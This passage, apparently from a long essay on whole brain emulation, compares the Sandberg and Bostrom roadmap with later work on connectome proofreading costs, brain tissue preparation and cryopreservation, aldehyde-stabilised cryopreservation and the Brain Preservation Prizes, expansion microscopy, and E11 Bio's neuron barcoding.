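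By 2025, processing images had become a greater concern than taking them. Collins and colleagues called it the larger bottleneck, because software still makes mistakes when it traces neurons and people have to correct them. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons reports an estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, for a mouse brain with 70 million neurons. Imaging it would cost $200 to $300 million, and proofreading the traces would cost another $7 to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron.

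Proofreading doesn't fit neatly into either scenario. As long as people do it, it resembles throughput, since a richer project can hire more proofreaders. But better software could cut the cost abruptly. E11 Bio (2024), the research organisation where Huffman worked by 2025, expected its method to make whole-brain connectomes at least a hundred times cheaper, mainly by reducing human proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recent software has already brought proofreading costs down to about the level of imaging costs.

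The full cost of reconstruction was estimated at roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that rate, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost falling towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring a human connectome to $86 billion. But a zebrafish larva has only about 100,000 neurons, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace, so the cost per neuron may not apply to a human brain.

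More microscopes and cheaper proofreading would not solve the problem of working out how neurons behave from how they look, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as unsolved. Sandberg and Bostrom had warned that money does less to close gaps in neuroscience than to fix a shortage of machines. If this problem is the last obstacle, their surprise scenario becomes the more likely one.

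## How did the roadmap say brain tissue should be prepared?

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that preparation had to preserve the brain's fine structure and whatever chemical information an emulation needs, but they did not give a method. They thought existing techniques probably could not do this for a whole brain. Their section on embedding, fixation and staining is only two paragraphs long, and most of their discussion of preparation is scattered through the roadmap's pages on microscopes and image processing.

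### Fixing, embedding and staining

Dead tissue decays, it is too soft to cut into slices 50 nanometres thick, and most of its parts look alike under a microscope. Laboratories deal with these problems in stages. Fixation uses chemicals such as glutaraldehyde to bind proteins together and hold the cells' structures in place. Embedding fills the tissue with liquid resin, which hardens so that a knife can cut the tissue cleanly. Staining adds dyes or metals that make chosen parts stand out.

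All of this was routine in 2008 for small samples. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it was good enough to start work on small nervous systems, but emulating a whole brain would mean treating much larger volumes and tolerating far less damage. A diamond knife, for instance, cuts smoothly only if the resin has spread and hardened evenly throughout the block. A focused ion beam, which wears the surface away, should in principle cope with small flaws in the resin, but the ion beam instruments of the time could only handle blocks about a tenth of a millimetre across.

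The choice of microscope determines when staff can stain the tissue. For the knife-edge microscope, the stain must soak through the whole block before cutting starts, and few stains could do that. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested using genetically modified animals whose cells make their own stain or fluorescent marker. With ATLUM, staff can stain the slices after cutting and apply other stains later. In array tomography, researchers put thin slices on glass, label them with fluorescent antibodies that stick to particular molecules, take pictures, wash the antibodies off and repeat the cycle with new ones. They then add heavy metals and image the same slices in an electron microscope, which gives them both a chemical and a structural map of the tissue.

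Sandberg and Bostrom saw great promise in this combination because the usual stains for electron microscopy reveal little chemistry. Osmium tetroxide and other heavy metals mainly show cell membranes, and therefore the outlines of neurons. Most dyes bind to one target or a small group of targets, so identifying many chemicals would take many dyes. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that emulation would need better stains unless researchers could work out a neuron's function from its shape alone. They suggested that nanoparticles might help but did not propose a design.

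### Damage from cutting

Most scanning methods require cutting the brain into pieces first, and every cut destroys some tissue. The knife-edge microscope cuts a block in columns, and the damage between neighbouring columns can be up to 5 micrometres wide. If each column is as wide as the microscope's narrower field of view, 0.625 millimetres, the gap is only 0.8% of a column's width, but it is a hundred times the width of the thinnest axons. Several of these axons may enter the gap side by side. A fibre running straight across columns of this width for 10 centimetres would meet 160 gaps, and a tracing error at any one of them could connect it to the wrong cell.

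Sandberg and Bostrom thought these edges might be the main source of lost data in whole brain emulation and called solving the problem a high priority. They expected software to align the two sides of a gap reliably if the gap was small compared with the distance over which the surrounding image stays similar. Where larger volumes were lost, the emulation might have to use generic neurons and connections based on statistics from intact tissue. These could keep a network working, but they would not be a record of that person's brain.

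### Frozen brains

The roadmap allows for scanning a brain either immediately after death or after cryogenic storage. Several workshop participants, including Huffman, had written about cryopreservation, but Sandberg and Bostrom did not work out how to prepare a frozen brain for scanning. They came closest when they summarized Leitl's 1995 sketch, in which technicians divide a frozen brain into cubes less than a millimetre wide and thaw them one at a time for staining. They noted that Leitl described the freezing in more detail than the scanning.

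The roadmap also mentioned two advantages of very cold tissue. Water no longer drifts through it, so an MRI scan could take as long as necessary, although freezing also weakens the signal. Vitrified tissue, which has cooled into a glass without forming ice, can withstand a thousand times the usual X-ray dose without structural changes.

Cooling a brain without damaging it is harder. Ice crystals tear tissue apart, and preventing them requires high concentrations of antifreeze chemicals called cryoprotectants, which draw water out of the cells. According to *honey i shrunk the brain*, a 2026 commentary on LessWrong, researchers in earlier attempts to vitrify brains without fixing them first could see synapses, but the tissue had shrunk so much that they could not follow individual fibres. A 2024 review, *Structural brain preservation*, also describes rabbit brains with shrunken cells and images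 that were difficult to interpret. Brains in this state might still contain the necessary information, but the tracing methods Sandberg and Bostrom had in mind could not have recovered it.

### Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation

In 2015 Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy of the company 21st Century Medicine published a method that fixes the brain before cooling it. They pump glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels, then add cryoprotectant and cool the brain to −135 °C. Fixed cells are less prone to shrink or swell when the concentration of the surrounding solution changes. The chemical bonds that glutaraldehyde forms are irreversible, so the brain can never live again. This doesn't rule the method out for emulation, which only needs the brain to be readable.

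McIntyre's team used the method to win both Brain Preservation Prizes, for a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018. The prizes were awarded by the Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit whose president is Hayworth, the inventor of ATLUM. The larger prize, $80,000 for the pig brain, required the team to preserve the synaptic connections of a whole large mammal brain in a way that would last more than a century. Hayworth and the Princeton neuroscientist Sebastian Seung judged the rabbit brain, according to *The Small Mammal Brain Preservation Prize Has Been Won* (Prisco, 2016).

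The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* describes the procedure for the pig brain. Hayworth watched the team take the solid brain out of cold storage, warm it and cut it up, and he saw no sign of ice damage. Sections from four blocks of tissue were then stained and set in plastic, and he took them away for imaging. The images came from a roughly random spot in each of four sections. The synapses looked as good as those in ordinary glutaraldehyde-fixed tissue, and the fibres appeared traceable. The main flaw was abnormal clumps of fat molecules inside cells, which did not seem to interfere with tracing.

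This is good evidence that the method can preserve wiring, but the sample was very small. The eight image volumes that the foundation released total less than a ten-thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Hayworth checked several other regions with similar results, but samples could not show that "every neuron and synapse looks beautifully preserved", as he said of the rabbit in the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Newly invented Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation procedure wins Brain Preservation Prize*. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *21st Century Medicine’s Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation*, the foundation had helped to fund the experiments, so it was not a disinterested judge. It did publish the pig images, so other researchers can check them.

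Matching ordinary fixed tissue is also a limited achievement, because fixation itself changes the brain. In *Ultrastructural analysis of adult mouse neocortex comparing aldehyde perfusion with cryo fixation*, Korogod, Petersen and Knott (2015) compared chemically fixed mouse tissue with tissue frozen very rapidly under high pressure. The frozen samples kept the natural space between cells and had more vesicles docked at their synapses, ready to release neurotransmitter. These differences probably matter little for tracing which neurons connect, but they could matter more for estimating a synapse's strength from its appearance, which an emulation may also require.

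The prize evaluation used sections 100 to 200 micrometres thick, so it did not test whether anyone could embed and stain an entire brain, and Sandberg and Bostrom's doubts about that step remained unresolved. The Brain Preservation Foundation announced the pig prize in *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain*, where it reported Hayworth's view that the method probably also preserves the identities and positions of ion channels. The foundation declined to support offering the procedure to human patients on the basis of one laboratory demonstration.

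### Human brains

A human brain usually reaches the laboratory hours or days after death, when its blood vessels no longer carry fluid well. *Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain*, a 2026 review, explains that this problem begins within minutes after blood flow stops and can leave some regions more poorly supplied than others. Future Timeline (2026) reports that a team associated with Nectome, a company McIntyre co-founded, has since preserved the fine structure of whole pig brains after death with a modified version of his method.

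Good flow of fixative through a brain does not guarantee good preservation. Slaughter, Garrood and colleagues (2026), in *Perfusion quality does not necessarily predict ultrastructural preservation after hyperosmotic brain perfusion*, pumped a fixative with added dehydrating agents through three human brains and one dog brain. The brains looked adequate or better from the outside and on medical scans, but an electron microscope showed shrunken fibres and distorted membranes.

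The alternative is to soak the brain in the chemicals. In *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026) fixed three human brains that had arrived 46 to 117 hours after death, then soaked them in increasingly strong cryoprotectant. CT scans showed that the chemicals took about nine months to spread throughout. The group tested the effect of freezing separately, on pieces of dog tissue about 1.5 centimetres across. Pieces put in the freezer too soon had ice damage in the white matter, while a slower procedure preserved the tissue's fine structure. These results support the method for small pieces, but the whole human brains showed only how long the chemicals take to spread. Staining a human brain in one block would presumably take even longer, since antibodies are much larger than the molecules in this study.

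### Making the tissue bigger

Sandberg and Bostrom considered several ways to change the optics of light microscopes so that they could resolve details smaller than their usual limit of about 0.2 micrometres. Expansion microscopy, which appeared in 2015, changes the tissue instead. Balwit explains in *Barcoding Brains* that researchers soak a slice of brain in the ingredients of a gel much like the absorbent material in nappies. The gel forms throughout the slice and attaches to the tissue. Rinsing removes fats and sodium ions and leaves negative charges along the gel's molecules. These charges repel one another, so the gel swells evenly in all directions and carries the proteins with it.

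At eightfold expansion, an axon 50 nanometres wide becomes 400 nanometres wide, twice the limit of an ordinary light microscope. In terms of the original tissue, the microscope now resolves

200 nm / 8 = 25 nm.

Preparation thus achieves part of what Sandberg and Bostrom had planned to use electron microscopes for. It also makes chemistry easier to study, because the proteins stay in place and fluorescent antibodies can bind to them. But the rinse removes the fats that make up most of a cell membrane, so researchers need a different stain to see the shapes of cells.

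Volume grows with the cube of the expansion, here by a factor of 512. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would swell to about a quarter of a litre, and a human brain to roughly 600 litres. Cutting the tissue into slices keeps the pieces manageable but brings back the problem of matching fibres across damaged edges.

### Barcoding at E11 Bio

Andrew Payne launched E11 Bio in 2022, and Huffman's Foresight Institute profile lists him as a co-founder. The company combines expansion with a way of labelling neurons. Its researchers use harmless viruses to carry genes for short protein tags into a mouse's brain, where each neuron makes a random selection of the tags. After expanding the tissue, the researchers wash it with successive sets of fluorescent antibodies, much as in array tomography, to identify each cell's tags. The combination of tags acts as a barcode. If two pieces of fibre on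 either side of a gap have the same barcode, they probably belong to the same neuron.

In a 2023 talk for the Foresight Institute, Huffman said that E11 Bio had labelled neurons with barcodes at an injection site and found their synaptic projections up to three millimetres away without examining the tissue in between. It had also used expansion microscopy to confirm synapses. Three millimetres is 600 times the width of the damage between the knife-edge microscope's columns, so barcodes could do much to solve the problem that Sandberg and Bostrom had called a high priority.

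By December 2024, the organisation had a pilot map of a small part of a mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory. Payne (2024) presented it in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*. The map used 18 different tags, each of which can be present or absent, allowing 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations, or barcodes. Payne reported that software traced neurons significantly better with the barcodes than from greyscale images alone. There were still too few barcodes for a whole brain. If the 70 million neurons of a mouse used all of them equally, about 267 would share each one. This may be enough to tell neighbours apart, but it becomes less reliable over long distances.

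A more basic difficulty for human emulation is that barcoding, unlike expansion, needs living cells to make the tags, so nobody can barcode a brain already in storage. A person would need the viral treatment throughout the brain before death.

E11 Bio's targets far exceed its results. In 2023 Huffman gave the goal as a hundredfold improvement in speed and cost within five years, and in late 2024 Payne again gave a five-year timeline for the same cut in cost and a complete mouse connectome. To reach these goals, Payne planned to increase both the number of barcodes and the imaged volume about tenfold every year. Balwit puts the target price at $100 million.

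Payne starts from the Wellcome Trust's estimates of $300 million for imaging and $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images. He expects to make imaging ten times cheaper and aligning and segmenting ten to a hundred times cheaper, but together they would still cost $38 to $110 million. Meeting the target therefore requires human proofreading to become almost free, and Balwit notes that nobody yet knows how much of that labour the barcodes will save.
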